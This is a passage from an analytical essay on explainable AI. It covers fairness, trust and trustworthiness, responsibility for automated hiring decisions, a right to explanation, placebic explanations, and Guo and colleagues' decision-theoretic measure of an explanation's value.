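Using explanations to reduce unfairness carries a further risk. Many of the proposed methods make a model rely less on sensitive features, on the assumption that such reliance is wrong. But Deck and colleagues point out that the same test score can mean different things for different groups, because some people can afford coaching and retakes. Suppose a 6 from applicants who took a hiring test once predicts the same job performance as an 8 from applicants who paid for coaching. A system without data on applicants' backgrounds will underrate the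 first group. A developer may understand that the system uses background data and still make it less fair by removing that data. To choose the right fix, she also needs a view about what fairness requires in this case and why.

Explanations do seem to help show what recourse rejected applicants have, meaning what they could do to succeed. Suppose the company invites women and men at equal rates, but to reach the threshold, rejected applicants need on average three more years of experience if they are women and one if they are men. Sam's count wouldn't reveal this difference, but counterfactual explanations for everyone the company rejected could. Deck and colleagues regard fairness of recourse as an underappreciated part of formal fairness, though they cite a warning that people can manipulate counterfactual methods to hide such differences.

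An applicant such as April has to base her own judgement on an explanation that the company chose. Deck and colleagues describe a formal result by Le Merrer and Trédan that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't tell whether it is a lie. They also cite John-Mathews, who calls an explanation's ability to reveal unfairness its *denunciatory power* and found that providers have an incentive to choose explanations with little of it. April would be better off if an outsider such as Sam could compare explanations and decisions across many applicants.

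Deck and colleagues also doubt that explanations help the person in charge make fairer decisions. They report that popular attribution methods are unreliable for this, because a system's use of a sensitive feature is a poor guide to whether its outcomes are fair. A human reviewer without useful information may only lend legitimacy to the model's decisions, a situation they describe with Binns's phrase "humans-in-the-loophole".

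The claims that hold up are modest. Explanations can draw attention to inputs that deserve a closer look and show people what they would have to change, but neither benefit gives April a remedy. Deck and colleagues mention Leventhal's six components of a fair procedure, which include suppressing bias and *correctability*. Explanations may help with bias, but correctability requires something like an appeal process. Their survey only covers articles found in 2022, before many companies had language models that could generate long explanations of their own outputs. Newer methods may provide better information, but they couldn't provide an appeal process either.

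### Trust and trustworthiness

A company that can't prove its system is fair may hope that explanations will at least lead people to trust it. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, collect many statements of this hope from the literature and argue that it aims at the wrong thing. Trust is an attitude that a person has towards a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which they define relative to a person. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to someone in a given situation if and only if:

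- (a) it works properly in that situation, and
- (b) if that person believed (a), the belief would be justified.

Condition (b) is met if the manager would have good grounds for believing that the ranking works, whether or not he actually believes it. Because people have different grounds, the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a new cancer-detection system that might be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail, but not to an oncologist with no insight into it.

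One account deliberately leaves open what it means for an AI system to "work properly." On this account, a system that ranks job applicants has to be fair to work properly, even if its specification doesn't mention fairness. Anyone who wants to know whether the ranking is trustworthy must therefore first settle whether the system is fair.

People's trust in a system can fail to match its trustworthiness. A judge may trust a defendant-assessment system that is in fact racist, which is *unwarranted trust*. An elderly person may distrust a navigation system despite knowing that it is reliable, which is *failed trust*. The microchip paper by Speith and colleagues uses "trust" more narrowly, describing the goal of trust as dependence that fits the trustworthiness of the thing depended on, so the judge would not have achieved that goal.

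Better understanding should raise trust in some systems and lower it in others. Suppose the manager has accepted every ranking for a year because the developer told him the system was accurate. An explanation then shows him that the system treats all career breaks alike, whether the applicant was ill, raising a child or in prison. He now checks applicants with gaps himself and still relies on the ranking for everyone else. He trusts the system less on average but uses it better. The explanation would still count as a failure in a study that measured its success by how much trust it produced.

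Kästner and colleagues point out that an explanation might not increase trust if the person already trusts the system completely, if the explanation reveals a problem, or if the person can't understand or use it. They also cite experiments, including a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which explanations either made no difference to trust or reduced it. These results count against a general rule that explanations raise trust. They don't show whether participants were right to trust the systems less, which depends on how good the systems were.

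Kästner and colleagues think designers should prioritize trustworthiness. Designers have more control over it than over people's attitudes, which also depend on advertising, past experience and what friends think. A trustworthy system usually has better consequences even if people are wary of it, and trust in a bad system is unlikely to last once the system fails.

They argue that explanations help with condition (b), because a person who understands a system will often be better able to justify a belief that it works. They present this as a theoretical point, not an experimental finding. The claim is plausible, but understanding is not necessary for condition (b) in general. The oncologist could also have good grounds for relying on the cancer system if independent researchers had tested it on thousands of patients, even if he had no idea how it worked. Understanding is also not sufficient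 for trustworthiness, because an explanation can't make a broken system work. An explanation can contribute to condition (a) only if somebody uses it to repair the system.

Another difficulty is that Kästner and colleagues rely on an internalist notion of justification, on which, roughly, a belief is justified by reasons the person has access to. Suppose a reputable developer gives the manager a convincing but false explanation, and the system works properly for different reasons. The manager seems justified in believing that it works, and it does, so the definition appears to make the system trustworthy to him. Yet his understanding is mistaken, and he won't know when to stop relying on the system. Kästner and colleagues do say that *accurate* explanations help to provide justification, but their definition doesn't require accuracy.

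In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi connect the justification of a system's trustworthiness with the need to monitor it. They draw on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting something involves relying on it without constantly checking it. The manager in the example fits this account because he stopped monitoring some rankings and started monitoring others. His case also shows a tension between trust and oversight, since if explanations persuade him that he no longer needs to look at any of the rankings, he will trust the system but no longer oversee it for the company.

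### Responsibility for a decision

Suppose the hiring system rejects April because of her sex, without any human involvement. There may be nobody to blame if the developers could not have foreseen this decision and the company bought the best system available. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a good way to close the gap is to have a person make the final decision and to give that person an explanation of the system's recommendation.

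Baum and colleagues offer two reasons for wanting a person to be responsible. Someone who can expect blame has an incentive to decide carefully. Justice also seems to require that April can demand an acknowledgement or an apology from somebody. If she can't, she is in the same position as a person harmed by a natural disaster, even though people built and used the system that harmed her. They accept exceptions, such as film recommendations, where the stakes are very low, or self-driving cars when there is no time to hand over control.

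Their case for explanations depends on what philosophers call the *epistemic condition*, that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is aware, or in a position to be aware, of what she is doing. If someone turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, when a manager called Herbert follows an accredited system's biased recommendation to reject April, he knows that he is rejecting her. But if the system gives him no explanation, he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination.

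An explanation could put him in that position. In Baum and colleagues' version of the case, April is a Black woman, and the system has learned to use her university, hobbies and postcode as stand-ins for race. If an explanation listed these, Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black. He could then check how the system ranked similar applicants. But he has to know enough about discrimination to become suspicious, and Baum and colleagues admit that explanations won't guarantee this.

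The condition for responsibility requires only that Herbert be in a position to know, which means that he has access to information he is able to understand. If he has a clear explanation on his screen and doesn't read it, he can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't understand the system.

In their second argument, Baum and colleagues consider a case where Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in the top three, but the system places her lower. Its ranking may reflect bias, or it may reflect a pattern that people with her qualifications tend to leave for better jobs within months. Without an explanation, Herbert can't compare the reasons for the system's ranking with his own, so his choice between the two will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert agrees with it, and that when he disagrees and his own reasons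 aren't conclusive, he can't make a well-founded decision and so can't bear responsibility for it.

Some simple arithmetic supports one half of this dilemma and weakens the other. Suppose Herbert and the system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). Agreement is therefore useful to Herbert even without an explanation, though less so if he and the system tend to make the same mistakes. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the answers alone give him no reason to prefer either one. An explanation could help him choose. For example, if Herbert learns that the system predicts April will leave early, and he knows that the job lasts only six months, he has a good reason to overrule it.

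Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement. If the system had been right 95% of the time and Herbert 80%, he could reasonably defer to it without knowing its reasons. But companies rarely have such figures for the applicants they reject. And a good average record wouldn't enable him to know that he was discriminating against April in particular.

In cases like these, access to the system's reasons is close to necessary for responsibility, rather than just a means to it, but it isn't sufficient. If Herbert's employer punishes him for departing from the ranking, or gives him two minutes per applicant, he may understand that the system is discriminating but be unable to do much about it. It would be unjust to give him the explanation and then blame him for a decision he had no power to make.

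### Informed self-advocacy

Making Herbert responsible gives April someone to blame, but she also needs to be able to use the information herself. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this right on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C. The city used a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers and decide whom to fire. After colleagues lost their jobs, Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

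Informed self-advocacy consists of three groups of abilities. *Representation* is the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers, for example by having a say in what the rules should be. *Agency* is the forward-looking ability to navigate the rules to achieve one's goals. *Accountability* is the backward-looking ability to hold decision-makers responsible for mistakes or unfairness. Agency and accountability support each other. For example, April has little reason to spend two years gaining a qualification if the company might overlook it and refuse to correct the error.

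To have agency, April must be able to predict how the system will treat her application and, after a rejection, change an input that affects the decision. A counterfactual explanation might be enough to tell her what to change. She also needs the time and money to make the change, and the company has to keep its rules reasonably stable. If it retrains the system every six months, a perfect understanding of today's rules may be useless by the time she reapplies.

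Accountability requires different information. The attribution of −2 points to April's gap is a *causal* explanation of what produced the decision. To decide whether to complain, she also needs a *normative* explanation of the reasons meant to justify it, such as evidence that long gaps predict poor performance in this job. Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people both kinds of explanation, stated in terms of the rules they apply. April then needs somewhere to take her complaint and someone with the power to reverse the decision.

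Representation depends least on understanding the model. April can tell the company that career breaks for childcare shouldn't count against applicants, even if she doesn't know whether the model counts them that way. Knowing that it does would help her choose what to argue about, but only the company can give her a hearing.

Vredenburgh limits her argument to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. Decision-makers in these institutions have power over people's prospects, and they may use it badly or know little about the people affected. She includes private institutions if they distribute goods that matter for justice, so an employer could qualify even though nobody forced April to apply. She also holds that a right must protect an important interest, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden. Her argument therefore depends on whether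 explanations protect people better than other measures, such as inspections by a regulator.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but deny that people have a general right to them. They argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. As *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

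The disagreement is partly about whether other protections could replace April's understanding. Suppose an independent inspector reviewed every rejection and reversed the unfair ones. April would get much of what she wanted from accountability without understanding anything about the system, and probably more than she would get from an explanation with no right of appeal. But the inspector couldn't replace the understanding that is part of agency. To decide whether to take a course, look for more experience or apply to a different company, April would still have to know something about how the system would respond.

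There is little evidence so far that explanations give people these abilities in practice. Deck and colleagues found little guidance on how to design explanations for informed self-advocacy, and knew of no adequate tests of the existing proposals for what affected people should receive. Vredenburgh's proposal includes causal explanations about whole populations, provided by experts whose help is free, so applicants don't have to work everything out themselves. Such an expert could tell April that the deduction for gaps lowers next year's invitation rate from 40% to 25% for women but only to 34% for men, which she couldn't have worked out from her own rejection.

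## Whether explanations must work through understanding

A company can equalise its invitation rates without understanding its model any better. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan recommends pursuing goals directly in roughly this way. She argues that people who worry about opaque algorithms ultimately want something like fair treatment, and that researchers can pursue this without settling what anyone understands. In her view, the terms "explainability" and "understanding" are so hard to define that they cause more problems than they solve.

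If Krishnan is right, XAI researchers only have to show that people reach a goal more often with an explanation than without one, whether or not the explanation improves their understanding.

### Going straight for the goal

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses London's observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by choosing treatments based on theories that later proved false. London concludes that we should choose algorithms as we should choose drugs, by testing how well they work.

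Buijsman objects that a drug is the wrong comparison. An AI system that makes diagnoses takes over part of a doctor's reasoning, and doctors can usually give reasons for a diagnosis or a prescription even if they can't explain the chemistry. He adds that the harmful treatments show why it matters what a decision was based on. But he leaves open whether we trust doctors for their reasons or for their record. His reply therefore gives more support to asking for reasons when there is no good record, as with applicants the company never hired, than when there is one.

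Buijsman also discusses a "Catch-22" proposed by Robbins. To use an explanation of an important decision, a person has to know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that anyone who knows this could write the considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman points out that people can recognise a cat or a good driver without being able to write down the rules they use. A hiring manager may likewise see that a rejection rests on something irrelevant without a formula for a good employee.

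Durán and Jongsma fear an infinite regress, because a tool that explains an opaque model needs another tool to show that its explanations are accurate. They would rather base trust on the reliability of the process that produces the results. Buijsman replies that some explanations are accurate by construction. For example, a counterfactual method correctly identifies the smallest change that reverses a decision, given a stated way of measuring change. April could check a counterfactual without a second tool by submitting the altered application.

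Speith and colleagues agree with Krishnan that no single kind of understanding serves every goal, but they have two reasons for studying understanding anyway. One is that different goals often require the same ability. April has to judge whether her rejection was reasonable before she can hold the company to account, and the manager has to make the same judgement to oversee the system. Researchers who treated accountability and oversight as separate projects might solve the same problem twice. Combining the projects may not save much work, though, since April and the manager know different things and may need different explanations.

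Their other reason is that we need to know why an explanation helped. Suppose the company starts sending explanations and complaints fall by half. Applicants may now be able to see that the decisions are fair, or the explanations may look so official that people give up. The difference matters if the next version of the system is unfair, because only applicants who can judge the decisions will start complaining again.

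Krishnan could answer that the company chose the wrong goal. It should want complaints to rise when decisions are unfair, and it could test for this by showing people both fair and unfair decisions. This is a good answer, but Speith and colleagues would use almost exactly the same test to measure people's ability to assess a system. When a goal depends on people responding correctly to new situations, researchers can end up running the same experiment whether they pursue the goal directly or study understanding.

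### Trust without understanding

A statement can persuade people just by looking like an explanation. Researchers study this with *placebic* explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no information about the model. An example is "The system ranked you tenth because its analysis placed you tenth."

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments of this kind. In one, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when they saw a placebic explanation than when they saw none. Another found that placebic explanations could lead people to trust a system they shouldn't. Any such effect on trust is part of the direct effect, *c′*, because an empty explanation can't teach anyone how the system works.

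The effect doesn't always appear. In one experiment, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not from a machine. In another, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. April might therefore find an empty sentence more reassuring in a letter from the manager than on a screen. *Beyond Satisfaction* used chess puzzles to compare placebic explanations with ones that contained real information, and people did significantly better on tests after the informative ones. An explanation's form alone may be enough to produce trust, but it seems to help much less than real content when people have to solve a problem.

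True statements can also produce trust without understanding. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of telling users that the best physicians in the country contributed to a system. That may be a good justification for using the system, but it doesn't tell users how the system works or where it fails.

The people who provide explanations may prefer ones that work without producing understanding. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), explanations in these apps are meant to create enough trust for patients to follow the app's advice on where to seek care, which reduces the burden on the health system. Patients want to know what is causing their symptoms. An explanation that persuades them to stay at home but teaches them nothing meets only the provider's goal.

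People can also trust an AI system without an explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites findings that people tend to trust algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm works. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the common assumption that explanation makes trust possible, and argues that people may also need trust because explaining is difficult. For example, an applicant who can't follow the company's explanation has to decide whether to trust the company anyway.

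*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Bigdeli et al., 2025) discusses a stricter proposal for how explanations could lead to trustworthy AI, in which the user must understand the model's true reasoning and that reasoning must match what the user already considers acceptable. An empty explanation fails the first condition. But a manager who thinks people with career breaks are unreliable could meet both conditions with a model that relies on the same prejudice, so correct understanding doesn't guarantee that trust is deserved.

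Some goals may seem important enough to pursue without understanding the model. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the *proximate* aim of XAI, which is to explain some aspect of a model, from its *ultimate* aim, which depends on where people use the model and may have nothing to do with explanation. In medical practice, for example, the ultimate aim could be to save lives. Boge cites a conference where all but one person in the audience chose a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death over a robot with a 2% risk, knowing that nobody could explain how the robot worked.

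With the robot, 13 fewer patients in every hundred would die. Even an empty explanation would save lives if it persuaded patients to choose the robot. But Boge describes the aim as the *consentful* use of the most reliable methods, and patients who agree because of an empty explanation haven't given informed consent. They might have agreed just as readily if the robot had been the more dangerous option.

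### Measuring the value of an explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) provide a mathematical way to judge explanations by the decisions they improve, using formulas that have no term for understanding. They were responding partly to weak experimental results, including a meta-analysis in which explanations didn't significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

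A *decision task* consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) that scores action *a* in state *s*. A *signal* is whatever the decision-maker sees before acting, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction, an explanation or all three.

To find the most that a signal could be worth, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. The agent sees a signal *v*, updates its beliefs correctly and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is the *rational benchmark*:

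$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid v)}\,[u(a,s)]\right]$$

Without a signal, the agent knows only the overall probabilities and has to choose the same action every time. Its score is then the baseline, $R_\varnothing$. The *value of information* is the difference:

$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing one scores a constant ε either way, because nobody finds out whether the patient has the disease. Suppose ε is 0.5 and 40% of patients have the disease (the 40% is invented, as are the figures for the signals below). Doing a biopsy on every patient then scores 0.4 on average and doing none scores 0.5, so the best average score without a signal is 0.5.

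Now add a signal that divides the patients into two equal groups. In one group 80% have the disease, and in the other nobody does. The ideal doctor does biopsies only in the first group, which score 0.8 on average, and gets 0.5 for each patient in the second:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The signal is worth 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15.

A different signal might divide the patients into groups where 45% and 35% have the disease. The doctor would know more about each patient, but both probabilities are below 0.5, so she would still do no biopsies and the signal would be worth nothing. Guo and colleagues' measure therefore counts learning only if it changes a decision.

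### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

The main theoretical result, Proposition 1, concerns an agent who already has the features of a case, *X*, and the model's prediction, *Ŷ*. The explanation, *Z*, is computed from *X* and *Ŷ*.

1. Because *Z* is a fixed function of *X* and *Ŷ*, an agent who has both could work out *Z* without seeing it.
2. Seeing *Z* therefore doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the state, and so doesn't change the best action.
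3. The agent's expected score is the same with the explanation as without it:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more valuable for any decision. By the same reasoning, the prediction is also worthless to an ideal agent who has all the inputs the model used. If explanations help real people, it must be because those people differ from the ideal agent.

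Guo and colleagues call this an assumption of irrationality, which seems too harsh. The ideal agent knows how likely the disease is given every possible X-ray, but a doctor may be perfectly rational without knowing this. The proposition also applies only if the agent has the features. A manager who saw only April's rank, and not her application, could learn something from an explanation even if he reasoned perfectly.

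They describe three ways in which an agent can fall short. A *misinformed* agent works with a degraded version of the features, like a tired doctor who misses details in an X-ray, and may find an explanation easier to use than the full image. A *misoptimising* agent has accurate beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action. An explanation may help this agent judge how likely the prediction is to be correct, and so decide when to follow it. An *uninformed* agent knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the truth, and must be told something about the truth directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result that people without intuitions about a task can't use an explanation of the model to judge its answers.

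Guo and colleagues therefore rely on understanding again when they explain why an explanation might help. An agent who can judge whether a prediction is likely to be correct has the ability that Speith and colleagues call assessing. The formulas can show that an explanation improved decisions without including this ability, but a designer who wants to build another useful explanation would probably want to know about it.

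### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues recommend calculating three values in turn, the first of them before anyone has made a decision.

| Value | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The ideal agent's score with all the features and with no signal | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ |
| Human-complementary | The ideal agent's score with all the features and with only people's unaided decisions, $A^H$ | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ |
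| Behavioural | People's actual scores with and without the explanation | $B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ |

The theoretic value of an explanation measures how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart, so it doesn't depend on the explanation itself. If this value is small, no explanation of individual cases is likely to help much. The human-complementary value measures how much useful information people aren't already using. The behavioural value has to be measured in an experiment, and it can be negative.

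To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues divide the theoretic value into the part that the explanation conveys by itself, $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, and the part that remains in the features, $R_X - R_Z$. They caution that the explanation that conveys more by itself may not be the more useful one. For example, a notice that the model is often wrong is the same for every applicant, so it contains no information specific to April. It could still help the manager more than a bar chart if it led him to use what he knows.

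They illustrate the method with a database of chest X-rays and patient records. The state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, as indicated by blood tests, and the utilities were those of the biopsy example with ε = 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline. By themselves, LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar cases all conveyed much less than this, though the similar cases conveyed more than LIME and SHAP.

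The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the unaided decisions contained almost no useful information beyond the overall rate of disease. But Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule-based model to radiology reports instead of collecting them from doctors, so the result may reflect the rules more than how doctors decide.

The benchmark is also less reliable than the formula suggests. Since no two X-rays are identical, an ideal agent could match each one in the data to its outcome and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases together, but they warn that people who see the original, ungrouped cases may then be able to beat the benchmark.

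### What happened to people's decisions

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people worked with an AI system. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model, some saw similar reviews, and some saw highlights on words chosen at random.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
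|---|---|---|
| Highlights from the model | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random highlights | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random highlights couldn't teach anyone how the model worked, yet they produced about 70% as much improvement as the real ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the benefit of the real highlights may therefore not have come from understanding the model. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. It may also have made the AI's predictions more convincing, which would have raised accuracy if the AI was better at the task than the participants, who were not very good at it without explanations.

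Following a system more often helps only while the system is more accurate than the person. Suppose the manager judges 60% of applicants correctly and the system 80%. If he follows the system for a random half of them, he will be right 70% of the time. If a meaningless explanation persuades him to follow it always, he will be right 80% of the time. But if a bad update then reduces the system's accuracy to 40%, the same explanation lowers his accuracy from 50% to 40%. Researchers who ended their experiment before the update would have counted the explanation as a success.

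In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 0.02, and explaining the case for both answers made people slightly worse at judging the beer reviews. Guo and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising because the explanations contained little useful information that people weren't already using. They suggest testing people without explanations first, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply what people are missing. This is sensible advice, but they made their diagnosis after seeing the results. The diagnosis also fits poorly with the random highlights, which helped people despite containing no information about the model.

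Guo and colleagues' last test comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to tell which of the two had produced a given text. The explanations listed up to five features that a *sparse autoencoder* had identified as active inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to interpret.

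The top three features contained nearly all the useful information, and an ideal agent gained little from a fourth or fifth. Actual accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker was failing to use information it already had, and suggest training as a remedy.

The decision-maker in this test was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so the results are not evidence about human auditors. Also, the instructions called Qwen a "model security analyst" only in the version with features. This may explain some of the difference between having features and having none, but not the rise from one feature to five.

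### Goals that are hard to score

Guo and colleagues' method applies to any task where the decision-maker is uncertain about the true state. People may agree on the states but disagree about the utilities. In the biopsy example, the signal worth 0.15 when ε is 0.5 is worth 0.10 when ε is 0.2. It is worth nothing when ε is 0.9, because an 80% chance of disease then isn't enough to justify a biopsy. Guo and colleagues propose using the worst case over a range of possible utilities. This is safe, but if the range is wide, even a very informative signal can have a value of zero.

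Whether April's rejection was fair is harder to score, because people disagree about the state itself. One person thinks an employer may consider career breaks if they predict performance, and another thinks it may not. Using a range of utilities doesn't cover this disagreement, because the two people would still disagree about whether the decision was fair even if they agreed on how bad every mistake was.

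Explanations may be most important when nobody can state the problem completely. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that this is when people need them. A developer can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, for instance, and a person's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program. Krishnan's advice to pursue goals directly is also hardest to follow in these cases, because somebody first has to say precisely what the goal is. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people don't need explanations when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when a problem is so well studied that they can trust the system. Their examples include sorting post and avoiding aircraft collisions.

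The same difficulty arises when an explanation reveals something nobody was looking for. An evaluation with the states "accurate" and "inaccurate" would have given LIME no credit for exposing the wolf classifier's reliance on snow if the test pictures also contained snow. The decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' audit had to answer a single question about toxic comments, but a real auditor may not know which question to ask.

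Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) offer a partial solution in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They also define a good explanation as one that raises the listener's expected reward, but they allow for cases where nobody knows what decision the listener faces. They point out that people who ask "why?" often have no particular choice in mind, since otherwise they could ask what to do. They propose a *manipulation game* as a stand-in for the unknown decision. The listener picks one variable to change, and scores a point in every possible situation where changing it would reverse the outcome.

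For April, the outcome is the company's decision. In an example with ten equally likely applications, changing the employment gap would reverse the decision in six and changing the test mark would reverse it in two. Before reading an explanation, April picks the test mark, so her expected score is 0.2. If the explanation leads her to pick the gap instead, her expected score rises to 0.6, so the explanation's value is 0.4. This calculation doesn't require knowing whether she wants to reapply, complain or advise a friend.

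This game tests what Speith and colleagues call intervening, so when the goal is unknown, Harding and colleagues fall back on measuring something very like understanding. That is a good argument for keeping understanding as a step between explanations and people's goals, at least as preparation for goals that nobody can list in advance. But the game covers only causes, so April could score perfectly and still not know whether the company had a good reason for penalising gaps.

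Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker wants only to help the listener, but a company that fears complaints may have other aims. If the company told April that her test mark was the problem, she might spend a year studying for a test that couldn't have changed the result. By Harding and colleagues' measure, such an explanation can have negative value for April, meaning she would have been better off with no explanation.

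## How the stakeholder and the context change the chain

Suppose the company truthfully tells April that the system would have invited her if she had had 7.2 years of experience. If she is planning her career, she learns that she needs another 3.2 years. If she suspects discrimination, the explanation doesn't help, and it may put her off asking about her employment gap. A rejected applicant who works as a recruiter could get more out of the same explanation, because she would know that four years is plenty for this kind of job and would ask what else had counted against her.

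### Roles, knowledge and tasks

Langer and colleagues sort people by role into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. IEEE P7001, an engineering standard for transparent systems, also sorts people by role. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) lists the standard's groups as end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. April fits none of the standard's groups well, since she doesn't use the system and is more than a bystander.

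Other researchers sort people by what they know. Hummel and colleagues cite a scheme by Mohseni and colleagues that divides end users into novices, data experts and AI experts. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) discusses a mixed scheme by Suresh and colleagues, who also break people's needs into small tasks, such as finding out how an input affects the output, and the larger objectives and goals these tasks serve.

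| Basis | What it helps to predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What a person wants and has the power to do | Which information the person can follow |
| Knowledge | Which information the person can follow | What the person wants it for |
| Task | Which ability the person needs | Whether the person can act on it |

For example, April and a rejected data scientist have the same role and may both want a fair decision, but of the two, only the data scientist could understand a table of correlations. The company's developer could understand it too, but she would use it to fix the model.

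Winikoff and colleagues report that the stakeholders Hoffman and colleagues interviewed took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. The hiring manager is an ordinary user while he goes through the day's rankings, but he has to think like an investigator once a complaint arrives. Designers can use the stakeholder classes to check that they haven't forgotten anybody, but they still have to find out what each person is trying to do.

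### Working backwards from a goal

Choosing an explanation method is difficult because one property of a method can affect several needs, and one need can depend on several properties. Vermeire and colleagues propose writing a card for each method and another for each stakeholder, then having an expert match them case by case, but they give no general rule for matching them. The chain can help because it puts an ability between the goal and the information.

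Take the hiring manager, and suppose that the system is the three-input formula with its threshold of 4.

1. **Goal.** Nobody should lose an interview only because of a career break for illness or childcare.
2. **Ability.** The manager has to assess rejections, and in particular to pick out the ones that depended on the gap.
3. **Information.** For each rejected applicant with a gap, he needs to know whether the system would have invited that person without it. He also needs the reason for the break.
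4. **Method.** The developer reruns the system on these applications with the gap removed, lists those where the result changes, and puts the applicant's own account of the break beside each one.

A bar chart of attributions would serve this goal badly. April scores 2.4 with her gap and 4.4 without it. Another applicant, with 2 years of experience, a test mark of 5 and a gap, scores 0.5, or 2.5 without the gap. Compared with a reference applicant who has no gap, both get an attribution of −2.0 for theirs, although the gap decided only April's case. Of the two, the list from step 4 would include only April.

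The list also suits the manager's working day. If the system rejects 30 people in a morning, three of them because of the gap, he has three applications to read closely. But the list covers only the problem that somebody thought of in step 1. If the system also penalised certain names, he wouldn't learn that from the list.

### Finding the broken link

Suppose that after three months, applicants are still losing interviews because of childcare breaks. Following the model's feedback arrow and trying another explanation method would often waste effort, because the fault may lie elsewhere.

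| Check | Fault if the check fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Do the listed rejections really change when someone resubmits the applications without the gap? | Inaccurate information | Correct the method |
| Can the manager tell which of ten new rejections depended on the gap? | The information doesn't produce the ability | Change the presentation or train him |
| Does he overturn the rejections he considers unreasonable? | He lacks time, authority or motivation | Change his job or his instructions |
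| Do these applicants then get interviews? | Something later in the process blocks them | Change that part of the process |

It makes sense to do the checks in this order because if the list is wrong, a manager who reads it perfectly will still overturn the wrong decisions and look as if he misunderstood it. Some faults also appear only in certain contexts. If he passes the second check on a quiet afternoon but misses cases in the busiest week of the year, he probably needs more time rather than a better list.

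Vermeire and colleagues propose that the expert demonstrate the chosen method to the stakeholder and discuss it with them. This could reveal that the manager has no time to use the list. His approval would be weak evidence that he understands it, however, because people often overestimate their understanding.

### Extending the chain to microchips

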